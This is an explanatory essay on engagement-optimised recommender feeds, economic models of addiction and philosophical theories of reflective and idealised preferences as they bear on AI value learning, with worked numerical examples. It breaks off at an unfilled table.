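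Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents a theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which the brain defines each reward as a goal, and this definition explains both the effort to get the reward and the emotion on receiving it. Evolution would then need only one specification for both purposes. On this view, wanting and liking only appear to be separate, and the effects that Berridge studies are learned approach towards rewards. Rolls accepts that dopamine controls this learned approach and contributes to addiction, so the dispute matters less to a designer of feeds than to a neuroscientist.

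### A session in two phases

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers, without modelling the brain. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones, an assumption that philosophers dispute. On a video app, for example, the person goes on to the next video automatically if the current one appeals to system 1. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place.

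Four quantities describe the situation:

- $v$ is the average value of a video to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- $W$ is what the time spent on one video would have been worth elsewhere, in his case asleep.
- $q$ is the probability, after each video, that system 2 is still interested. The authors call it the *span* of the content.
- $p$ is the probability that a video appeals to system 1. They call it *moreishness*, the quality that makes people reach for one more potato chip.

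In the first phase of a session, system 2 is still interested. Let $L$ be the expected number of videos in this phase. The man watches one video, and with probability $q$ the phase continues and he expects to watch another $L$. So $L = 1 + qL$, which gives $L = 1/(1-q)$. Each video gains him $v - W$ on average, so the phase is worth $(v-W)/(1-q)$.

The second phase begins when system 2 has had enough. He would now like to stop, but he can't if the last video appealed to system 1. With probability $p$ he watches another and faces the same risk again. The expected number of extra videos, $M$, therefore satisfies $M = p(1 + M)$, which gives $M = p/(1-p)$. These videos have no value to system 2, and each one costs him $W$. Adding the two phases gives

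$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

System 2 takes the second phase into account. If expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$, $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$. He wants to watch ten videos on average, and each is worth half a unit more than the sleep it replaces. The platform now makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

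| Moreishness $p$ | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | – | 0 (he quits) | 0 |

Someone who watches only session length would see every step down to the fourth row as progress. Then the man goes from his longest sessions to none at all. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going cold turkey, and they observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They also prove that, when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility, because as long as he still gains something from a visit, the platform can lengthen his sessions a little more.

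The platform in this model is benevolent, but it goes wrong because it can observe how long the user stays and not his utility. A video he wanted to watch and one he struggled to stop watching add to session length in the same way. A browser plug-in that he installed himself to rank videos by his past activity would have the same problem. Changing the platform's business model would not fix this, though it might fix other problems.

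### When engagement is a good guide

Suppose the man's average session grows from 10 videos to 14. Moreishness, $p$, may have risen from 0 to 0.8, which would lower his utility from 5 to 1. Or the content may have become interesting for longer, with $q$ rising from 0.9 to about 0.93 and $p$ staying at zero, which would raise his utility from 5 to 7. The average session length is 14 videos in both cases, so measuring it more precisely would not show which change had occurred.

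Longer sessions can also leave users worse off even without impulsive consumption. With no moreishness, content with $v = 1.2$ and $q = 0.95$ produces sessions of 20 items and a utility of 4, below the original 5. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They prove that in their model, maximising engagement (measured use of a service) can lead a platform to choose worse content in only two ways. The content that maximises engagement either is more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

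This result also implies that the content that maximises engagement is close to the best if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item. Suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.1, every item's average value lies within 0.01 of 1.5, and sessions with the best content last about 10 items. The user then loses at most about 0.37 out of a possible utility of about 5. If the values lie within 0.1 of 1.5 instead, the limit rises to about 2.2, because a small shortfall per item adds up over a session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most viewed calculus tutorials may well be the best, and give clickbait as a counterexample.

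Much real content falls between those cases, since a video that grabs attention may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that average value rises with moreishness, so that $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 to 11 videos and utility rises from 5 to 6, so a platform that pursues engagement also benefits its users. If $p$ keeps rising, utility falls to 4.2 at $p = 0.8$ and reaches zero near $p = 0.9$, when sessions last between 18 and 19 videos. An early experiment would show engagement and satisfaction rising together, and the platform might take that as a reason to continue.

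A platform needs other kinds of data to tell whether its users are consuming more than they want, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several. It can ask users how satisfied they are after a session. It can also count how many people open the app, because longer sessions combined with fewer visits suggest moreishness. Finally, it can insert breaks, which make little difference to people who still want to watch but give those who don't a chance to leave. Many departures just after breaks therefore suggest that users were watching more than they wanted to.

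Satisfaction surveys can miss unwanted viewing, though. In the example with $p = 0.8$, the model's formula gives an average utility of about zero for sessions of 14 videos and about 8.5 for sessions of 40. Very long sessions mostly happen on nights when the man is interested for a long time, because $q$ is higher than $p$. A survey would therefore show that his longest sessions were his best, although four videos in an average session were unwanted. Asking how many videos he had wanted to watch would be more informative, since he watches $p/(1-p)$ more than that on average. The number of unwanted videos is still not a good target by itself, because a user who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing.

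The number of thumbnails on a page also matters. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, a page with one thumbnail catches the man 20% of the time, a page with five 67%, and a page with ten 89%. More thumbnails also give system 2 better options, so some choice is good for him. In the paper's simulations, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, but the paper also gives a case where it is lower.

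The model assumes that the user's system 2 is unusually well informed. The user can predict how a visit will go, so he never makes visits that he should expect to regret, and on average a platform can't leave him worse off than if he had stayed away. At $p = 0.9$, a user who didn't know about the second phase would expect a utility of 5 but get −4, and he would open the app again the next night if he learned nothing from it. Awareness matters in other models of addiction too. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies how people's self-control problems and their awareness of those problems might lead them into harmful addictions and keep them there.

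### Heavy use as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that a person with stable preferences looks ahead and chooses the best path over a lifetime. They rejected the idea of two decision-makers. Their theory became a standard economic model of addiction.

In their model, utility at any moment depends on the addictive good $c$, on everything else the person consumes, and on a stock $S$ of past use that they call consumption capital. The stock grows with use and fades at a rate $\delta$, so $\dot S = c - \delta S$. For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers utility and may lower earnings. The person knows this and treats the future harm as part of the price, so a cigarette costs him what the shop charges plus the money value of that harm.

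A good is addictive for someone if using more of it now leads him to use more later. In the simplest version of the model, with an infinite life and an interest rate equal to the person's discount rate, this happens when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS},$$

where $\sigma$ is how heavily he discounts the future, $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much past use increases his appetite for another unit, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ is how fast the harm from each further unit of stock grows. Take $\delta = 0.1$, $\alpha_{cS} = 1$ and $\alpha_{SS} = -0.5$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the left side is 0.3 and the good isn't addictive. For a more impatient person with $\sigma = 0.4$, it is 0.6, and the same good is addictive.

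Strong addictions have a tipping point. Suppose that half the stock $S$ fades each year and that the person's best plan is to consume $0.6S - 2$ units. At $S = 20$ he consumes 10 units, which exactly replaces what fades. At $S = 22$ he consumes 11.2 while 11 fade, so the stock and his consumption rise every year. At $S = 18$ he consumes 8.8 while 9 fade, so both fall every year until he quits. A temporary shock can therefore have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who started using drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped when they came home, but some had built up enough of a habit to continue.

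The theory can also explain behaviour that looks irrational. When past and present use reinforce each other very strongly, moderate use is never the best plan, so a person who decides to stop does so all at once, accepting a large loss now for a larger gain later. Binge eating can occur if eating builds up both an appetite, which fades quickly, and weight, which is lost slowly and makes further eating less attractive. A person can also try several ways of quitting and fail at each one because he doesn't know in advance which method suits him.

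Becker and Murphy respond to the objection that addicts are often miserable and say they want to stop. They argue that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, for instance after a divorce or a death, and would be unhappier still without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits of changing outweigh the drawbacks.

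This is a serious argument when applied to the man in bed. He may have a stressful job and sleep badly anyway. The videos may be the best relief he has at one in the morning, and when he says he wishes he would stop, he may mean only that he would like relief with fewer drawbacks. A designer who took the videos away for his own good would be overriding the judgement of the person who knows most about his life. The framework also applies to jogging, music and religion, where past practice increases present enjoyment and few people would want anyone to intervene. Someone's use could rise over time in any of these cases.

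Heavy users also respond to health risks and prices, as the theory predicts. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third, although the harm they were avoiding was decades away. Another study found that even small increases in liquor taxes greatly reduced deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, which heavy drinking causes. People driven only by craving would not have reacted so much.

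However, the theory's definition of rationality is undemanding. A person who ignores the future completely still counts as rational in the formal model, and Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether anyone should call such a person rational. An economist can also defend the theory against the cocaine experiment by defining utility by what people choose and concluding that the button presses had some value. But under that definition, having more utility no longer means being better off in the ordinary sense.

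### Observations that would separate the theories

When a heavy user quits cold turkey, a platform can't tell from that alone which model describes him, because he would disappear from its logs in both cases. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, he quits when visits stop being worth it on average, while a rational addict quits when he falls below his tipping point.

Becker and Murphy proposed a test that uses prices. If a government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year, a forward-looking smoker should cut down now, because a habit he builds today will cost more to maintain later. A smoker who ignores the future would not cut down until the price rose. Gruber and Köszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that earlier studies of this effect were fragile and ran a better test, using state tax increases that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect.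 Cigarette consumption fell after the announcements.

They then showed that this result doesn't prove smokers are consistent, because a smoker can look ahead and still be inconsistent. Their model uses *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Suppose that tonight's videos are worth 6 to the man tonight but leave him 8 worse off tomorrow, and that he counts anything in the future at half its value. At one in the morning he compares 6 with 4 and watches. At noon the same day, both effects lie in the future, so he compares 3 with 4 and resolves to go to bed early. A consistent planner would make the same decision at both times. Because present-biased people still give the future some weight, a present-biased smoker also cuts down when he hears of a coming tax.

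The two models imply different cigarette taxes. If smokers follow a consistent plan, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smoking does to others. If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also cover the harm they do to their future selves, which Gruber and Köszegi estimate would raise it by at least a dollar a pack.

A better test of whether preferences are inconsistent is whether people will pay to have an option removed. A consistent planner never would, since he can ignore an option he doesn't want. A present-biased person might pay at noon for a lock that keeps him off an app at night. Gruber and Köszegi cite smokers' search for self-control devices as strong evidence of inconsistent preferences. A defender of rational addiction can answer that a stop-smoking clinic also makes quitting easier by offering advice and company, so a consistent planner might pay for it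 too. The clearest evidence would come from a device that only restricts, such as an app timer the user can't override. Field experiments with social media have offered people something close to that.

Another test is to compare how much people predict they will consume with how much they do. A consistent planner will sometimes misjudge how much he is going to smoke or scroll, but his errors should go in both directions. Gruber and Köszegi note that smokers err in one direction, by not recognising how hard quitting will be. Researchers can also take the good away and see whether people are happier. Since Becker and Murphy expect a large short-term loss from quitting, the experiment would have to last well beyond withdrawal to count against their model.

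In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) tested the rational addiction model on demand for cigarettes and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and more educated people. A service whose users are mostly teenagers therefore has less reason than other services to treat their viewing as a considered plan, though myopia about cigarettes may not extend to videos.

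### Habits and platforms that create them

In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, the user has the same preferences after a thousand sessions as after one. In the rational addiction model, past use changes what a person wants, but Becker and Murphy describe his preferences as fixed and only the stock $S$ as changing. To an observer who compared him with himself a year earlier, this would look like a change in preferences. Their model also has no seller who decides how habit-forming the product should be.

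*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that each choose an addictiveness $d$ and earn revenue in proportion to the attention they get. A higher $d$ makes the service worse overall but makes each additional minute on it more valuable. Users therefore prefer to join less addictive platforms, but they spend more time on the more addictive ones among those they have joined.

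Habit formation is one way this could happen. Suppose a woman gets used to spending $a_0$ minutes a day on a platform. Her later enjoyment depends on $a - d a_0$, where $a$ is the time she spends and $d a_0$ is a baseline created by the habit. If $a_0 = 30$ and $d = 0.5$, she needs 45 minutes to enjoy herself as much as she would have in 30 minutes without the habit. Her patient long-run self foresees this and decides which platforms to join, but her short-run selves decide how long to stay.

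Competition sometimes protects her. With the functions that Ichihashi and Kim use to illustrate their results, whether it does depends on how much attention she has to give.

| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When a user has little attention to give, a single platform gets all of it anyway and gains nothing by being addictive. Two platforms have to split her attention, and each can take some from the other by becoming slightly more addictive, so she ends up worse off despite having more choice. When she has more attention to give, a single platform makes itself addictive enough to capture all of it, which leaves her with no net benefit. Adding a second platform then helps her, because she can threaten to leave the first.

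The result for scarce attention depends on assuming that a monopolist choosing between equally profitable designs picks the one that is better for users. Ichihashi and Kim show that this assumption is unnecessary if making a service addictive costs money. Competing platforms can then become so addictive that they reduce their own profits, and they would all earn more under a common cap on addictiveness.

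A limit on use can help by changing the platform's incentives, which has little to do with the user's willpower. If the woman with one platform and an attention of 1.0 could spend at most 0.69, the platform would have no reason to be addictive, and her payoff would rise from 0 to 0.15. Addictiveness also falls to zero if the platform charges a fixed price instead of selling attention. But a fixed price isn't always better for users. Under the advertising model, a user who drops one platform can spend the time on another where extra minutes are worth a lot to her, so each platform may have to offer her more to keep her.

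Like Kleinberg and his co-authors, Ichihashi and Kim assume that a user knows what joining will lead to and can refuse. They say their model doesn't suit people who can join a service and then use it cautiously. It also seems unsuited to people who join without foreseeing the habit. Those people would have less protection, because a platform has to limit its addictiveness only for users who foresee it.

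Rivals can also affect a platform's design from one visit to the next. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which Instagram's competitors start serving more addictive content, so users start fewer sessions with them but stay longer in each. Instagram's best policy then becomes more addictive too, and the user interacts with Instagram more often. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this kind of escalation is possible.

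*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies economic theories of addiction to large-scale records of short-video use and reports severe addiction patterns. In tests on AddictSim, the paper's simulator of users, more varied recommendations reduced addictive behaviour. This result is about simulated users, and records of use can't show whether real users endorsed their viewing, the question that began the rational addiction debate.

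According to the paper, a platform could also use the same mechanisms to grow. The paper suggests that, for adults, the aim may shift from stopping use to managing it, and that a platform that knows when similar videos start to tire people can schedule content to keep them coming back without burning out. Such a platform could keep the man in the earlier example just short of the point where he quits. He would watch nearly 15 videos a night in bed for a utility barely above zero, an outcome the benevolent platform would reach only by mistake.

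## Arguments about reflective and idealised preferences

A platform that keeps people watching until their visits are barely worthwhile serves their impulses at the expense of their judgement. The obvious fix is to model what they would want if they thought it over, and serve that instead. Philosophers have debated versions of this idea since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences.

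### The best evening by three measures

What a person wants, likes and approves of can differ, so a machine that maximised only one of these might do very badly on the others. Suppose a machine controls how the man spends his evenings and can choose from four options. The scores are invented and run from −10 to 10.

| Evening | Wanting | Liking | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed that rewards him like a slot machine | 9 | 1 | −6 |
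| A device that produces pure pleasure | 2 | 10 | −5 |
| Accountancy lectures | −4 | −3 | 9 |
| Cards with friends | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Cards with friends comes second on every measure, so none of the three machines would choose it.

A machine built to maximise how much a man wants something, whether or not he enjoys it, would choose an online feed for him. In a 2011 blog post, *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, Scott Alexander explains how an activity can be motivating and unpleasant at once. A beginner at golf plays badly on most holes and berates himself, but an occasional good hole convinces him that he is about to improve. Wanting also depends on the setting. People who crave popcorn in a cinema feel no urge for it at a used-car dealership. The machine would therefore surround the man with reminders of the feed and space out its rewards. He could object that he spends every evening chasing something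 he hardly enjoys.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He argued that they would have reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things as well as feel as if they had done them. A man who has promised to ring his sister, for example, may want to actually ring her. A hedonist can reply that people are merely attached to the life they already have. Even if the hedonist is right, a pleasure device needs a way to measure pleasure. *Acknowledging human preference types to support value learning* suggests facial expressions, but Yudkowsky (2004) warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI trained to make people smile might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

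People don't approve of compulsions or of solar systems full of smiley faces, so maximising approval might be safer, but the machine that does so still sends the man to accountancy lectures every night. He would learn a great deal and have no fun. He might also approve of accountancy only because his father did. A reader of the preference-types post asked whether an AI that learned only from approval would undervalue wanting and liking, or whether people's disapproval of bad results would prevent this. That depends on what they are asked to approve of. On any one evening, the man may approve more of the lecture than of the card game, but he would probably object to a whole year of lectures. A machine that collects his approval one evening at a time would not detect that objection.

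Combining the measures helps. One rule in the post penalises each score by the square of its distance from the top of the scale. On the table's scale, cards with friends gets a penalty of 50 and the next best evening, the pleasure device, gets 289. But different rules can give different answers, as the post shows by comparing three for Bob, a dieter with a sweet tooth. By two of the rules, the best state is one where Bob sees sugar and eats it. The third rule uses the lowest of his three scores until it passes a threshold, then his approval, and then an average of all three. By that rule, the best state is one where he never sees the sugar. Choosing a rule for Bob is therefore a judgement about what matters in his life. The post suggests asking people how they want their own conflicting preferences combined.

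### What a log of behaviour leaves open

Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that a system can't avoid asking by working out the answer from what people do. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or the video may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have hated it, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The feed records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to show him more videos like it.

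With enough data, a platform can rule out some of these explanations. A talking spouse is as likely to interrupt one kind of video as another, so the interruptions average out over thousands of videos, but guilt doesn't, because a man may feel it every night. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that actions alone don't reveal preferences. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

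Platforms consider more than engagement. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted share counts for ten times as much as a predicted like, and a post that is certain to be clickbait loses ten points. But those penalties reflect the company's view of quality, and the formula has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who watches such things.

Brown's case rests on authenticity, which for him involves both knowing which desires one endorses and acting on them, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict fails to do. Brown thinks recommenders can help with the knowing. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. But recommendations can also mislead. In a hypothetical case, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims, only because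 she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim and cuts down contact with her relatives.

Brown wants recommenders to ask users what they would like to see and to explain their recommendations. He lists several ways to do this, from short surveys to a chatbot that adjusts the feed on request. He also admits that many users ignore the controls they already have, and that engineers can't yet explain the most complex recommenders in terms ordinary users would follow. His two aims are also in tension. If House had specified exactly what she wanted to watch, she might never have seen the series that made her think. Researchers had already run a trial of a recommender built on people's ideal preferences, so asking users what they would like to see is at least feasible.

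### What a better-informed self would want

A survey can only collect what people think now. Someone who is misinformed or tired may give an answer they would soon take back. Idealised preferences are meant to correct for this.

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *volition* is for box B, and to *extrapolate* his volition is to work out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

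Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because people can want things they don't want to want.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin from the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, meaning the wishes people would share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. He meant it as a starting point that humanity could use to choose something better, and he said in the essay that parts of it were already out of date.

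He names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a better-informed Fred might want any of several things. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. The distance is almost zero for the man in bed, because he already says he would rather be asleep. It is much harder to say whether a wiser version of him would leave his stressful job.

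Philosophers developed the idea of idealised preferences to define what is good for an individual. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him feel worse, or that clear fluids would help. Railton defines what is good for Lonnie as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want the actual Lonnie to want. In this case, that is clear fluids. Such theories are called *ideal-adviser* theories.

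The theory relies on what the adviser would recommend to Lonnie, who lacks his knowledge. The adviser's own wants would be a poor guide because he already knows everything. He would have no use for a map, for example, even if Lonnie needed one. On this theory, Lonnie should care about the recommendation because the adviser starts from Lonnie's own character and aims, not from a stranger's idea of a good life.

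In practice, though, someone has to work out what the adviser would say. Yudkowsky warns that people are bad at this and too eager to interfere with others for their own good. He thinks that in everyday life a helper should go only as far as the friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision.

### Separating wants from mistakes

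To find out what a person would want without their mistakes, a system has to know which of their actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't learn this from the person's behaviour alone, however much of it the system observes.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what he wants, and a *planner* $p$, which represents how he turns wants into actions, including his biases. Together these produce his policy, $p(R) = \pi$, which specifies what he does in every situation. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to split it into $p$ and $R$, and many splits fit equally well. Here are four that predict the man will watch videos at one in the morning.

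| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To watch videos | He does whatever he most wants |
| Not to watch videos | He does whatever he least wants |
| Nothing in particular | He watches videos whatever his wants are |
| To be asleep | He gives too much weight to the present moment |

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if the planner is strange enough, so the risk of serving the wrong one is large. *Regret* is how far a result falls short of the best achievable, as measured by the person's true reward function. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a machine does for a person, its regret is at least half the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

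Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. Take any planner $p$ and define its opposite $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A man who perfectly pursues what he wants behaves identically to a man who wants the opposite and perfectly pursues the reverse of what he wants. If simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a man's preferences and how he acts on them, the two descriptions are about equally simple, because the second needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Absurd descriptions, such as a man who wants nothing and behaves the same way anyway, are among the simplest. The realistic description is probably much more complex, since it has to record exactly how strong each bias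 is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim as a conjecture but do not prove it.

The usual way to infer preferences from behaviour is to assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, in which

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right).$$

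Here $P(c)$ is the probability of choice $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is its expected utility, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the man watches on 19 nights out of 20 and goes to sleep on the other. With $\beta = 1$, the model assigns watching a utility $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ higher than sleeping. If he had watched on only 12 nights, the difference would be 0.4. The model therefore treats a more frequent mistake as evidence of a stronger preference.

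Asking a person what he wants doesn't escape the theorem, because his answers are behaviour too, and a perverse enough planner could make him say the opposite of what he wants. To infer his preferences, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They point out that people make such assumptions about each other all the time, and largely agree on them. In 2005 the psychologist Stephanie Carlson and colleagues showed three-year-olds a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and told them that they would get the tray they didn't point to. Many pointed to the five, but no parent would conclude that those children wanted fewer treats.

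This is a good answer to the absurd cases, and a designer can safely assume that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. It helps less when sensible people disagree, as Becker and Murphy would with Gruber and Köszegi about the man in bed. If he buys a lock for his phone, that is evidence against Becker and Murphy, but only if we assume that buying the lock isn't itself the mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a proposal to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences, but point out that this too depends on limiting in advance the kinds of error people can make.

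### Whether there is an inner self to consult

The theorem assumes that the man has a true reward function, even if nobody can find it. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned this in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. *Preference purification* is their name for removing the effects of error from people's choices to recover their real preferences. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, and that psychologists have found no such agent.

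They use the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever of the cake and the fruit comes first on the counter. An economist who wants to purify a customer's preferences has to say which he would choose if he made no errors. But the customer knows what cake and fruit are, and he hasn't reasoned badly. He takes whatever looks appealing, which depends partly on its position. Someone who reasoned flawlessly and had ordinary human feelings could be swayed in the same way. If so, correcting the customer's errors would not reveal a preference between cake and fruit that holds regardless of their position.

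Psychologists have also found that asking about preferences can create them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive but oppose it when told how many die, though the odds are the same. People also express different preferences depending on whether the experimenter asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A survey of reflective preferences may therefore partly create the preferences it reports.

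Brown considers a philosophical version of the objection, which says that people create themselves rather than discover an existing self. Richard Rorty found this view in Nietzsche, and Brown largely accepts it. His example is a lawyer who went into law to please her parents and becomes dissatisfied only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job. Her wish to be a painter may not have existed before the question. But she can still get the answer wrong, because whether painting would suit her depends on facts about her, such as how she copes with working alone.

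A designer could also give up looking for a complete inner ranking and rely only on judgements that stay the same however people are asked. The cafeteria customer's choice between cake and fruit would fail this test, so the designer should leave that choice to the customer. The man in bed might pass, since he may say he would rather sleep whether he is talking to a friend at lunch, answering a survey on Sunday, or asking himself between videos.

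Even that isn't conclusive, because he may be repeating the conventional view that people ought to sleep more. It also isn't obvious that people see their lives clearly at noon. He is rested then and may have forgotten how much he needs the videos after a bad day. He could say which hour he trusts more, but his answer might also depend on the hour at which he gives it.

Sugden has argued that economists should care about people's opportunities to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. This avoids deciding who the real self is, and it treats people as entitled to make their own choices. It offers little to someone who has tried and failed to put his phone down every night for a year, because he already had the opportunity. He might welcome a different opportunity, such as a lock he can set in advance, but whether adding the lock is an improvement depends on which preferences count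 once it has closed, the ones he had when he set it or the ones he has now.

### Advisers who disagree or no longer resemble us

Suppose a person does have considered wants, and a system could extrapolate them. The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that there may still be no single fully informed adviser to listen to. To compare possible lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance. For example, part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community may be not knowing much about the alternatives, and an adviser who has already experienced city life can't experience that.

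The adviser could live the lives one after another, but then the earlier ones would affect how he experienced the later ones, and a different order might lead to a different verdict. Alternatively, he could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would produce one coherent point of view from which to compare the lives.

An adviser with so much knowledge might also be a poor judge of an ordinary life. Sobel suggested that the adviser might see his actual self's life as a healthy person might see a life with severe brain damage, and conclude that his actual self would be better off dead. Connie Rosati (1995) asked why anyone should accept such an adviser's authority. Absorbing all that information would change the adviser's character, and a person has no obvious reason to defer to the adviser merely because they were once the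 same person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates this change with a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief and a computer scientist who wonders whether a very large simulated grid would eventually go blank. If learning turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it isn't clear that the computer scientist's interests would be a guide to what was good for the hunter-gatherer.

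Railton can reply that the adviser has to consider what he would want if he were about to become the hunter-gatherer again, with the hunter-gatherer's pleasures and limitations, rather than recommend his own tastes. That removes the danger that he will prescribe computer science, but two advisers who learned things in a different order could still disagree.

Yudkowsky's essay offers a more practical reply, which is to give advice less weight as it becomes less certain and harder to explain. His example is a distant future self who has an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This prediction would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. Warnings should therefore count for more than positive instructions. He later moved these rules out of his starting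 design because he worried that they would make the design too hard to change.

For the man in bed, this suggests a modest role for idealised preferences. Imagine 100 plausible ways of informing him, each presenting the facts in a different order. He ends up wanting an earlier night in 97 of them and wanting to leave his job in 52. A system could reasonably act on the first preference, ideally after asking him. It should not act on the second, but it should make sure he keeps the option of leaving. With this caution, the theory no longer identifies what is ultimately good for him, which a video service doesn't need to know.

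### A system that changes the standard

All of these proposals judge a service by preferences that the service may have changed. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a model in which the machine's actions can change the reward function that represents a person's preferences over time. A designer then has to decide which version of those preferences to use when judging the result.

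An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision matters. A man likes thrillers, and a service will recommend one kind of material to him for two months. After the first month, his tastes adapt to whatever he has been given. The table shows how he would rate a month of each kind, out of 10.

| Material | By his initial tastes | By his changed tastes | On reflection at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
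| Thrillers | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Short videos | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| A celebrity fan channel | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Poetry | 3 | 7 | 8 |

The last column records what he says before any of this begins, after thinking about the kind of person he would like to be. He says he wishes he enjoyed poetry.

The initial standard applies his original tastes to both months. The current standard applies the tastes he has in each month, so short videos score 4 and then 9. The final standard applies the tastes he ends up with to both months. The totals are below, with the highest in each column in bold.

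| Material | Initial | Current | Final | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
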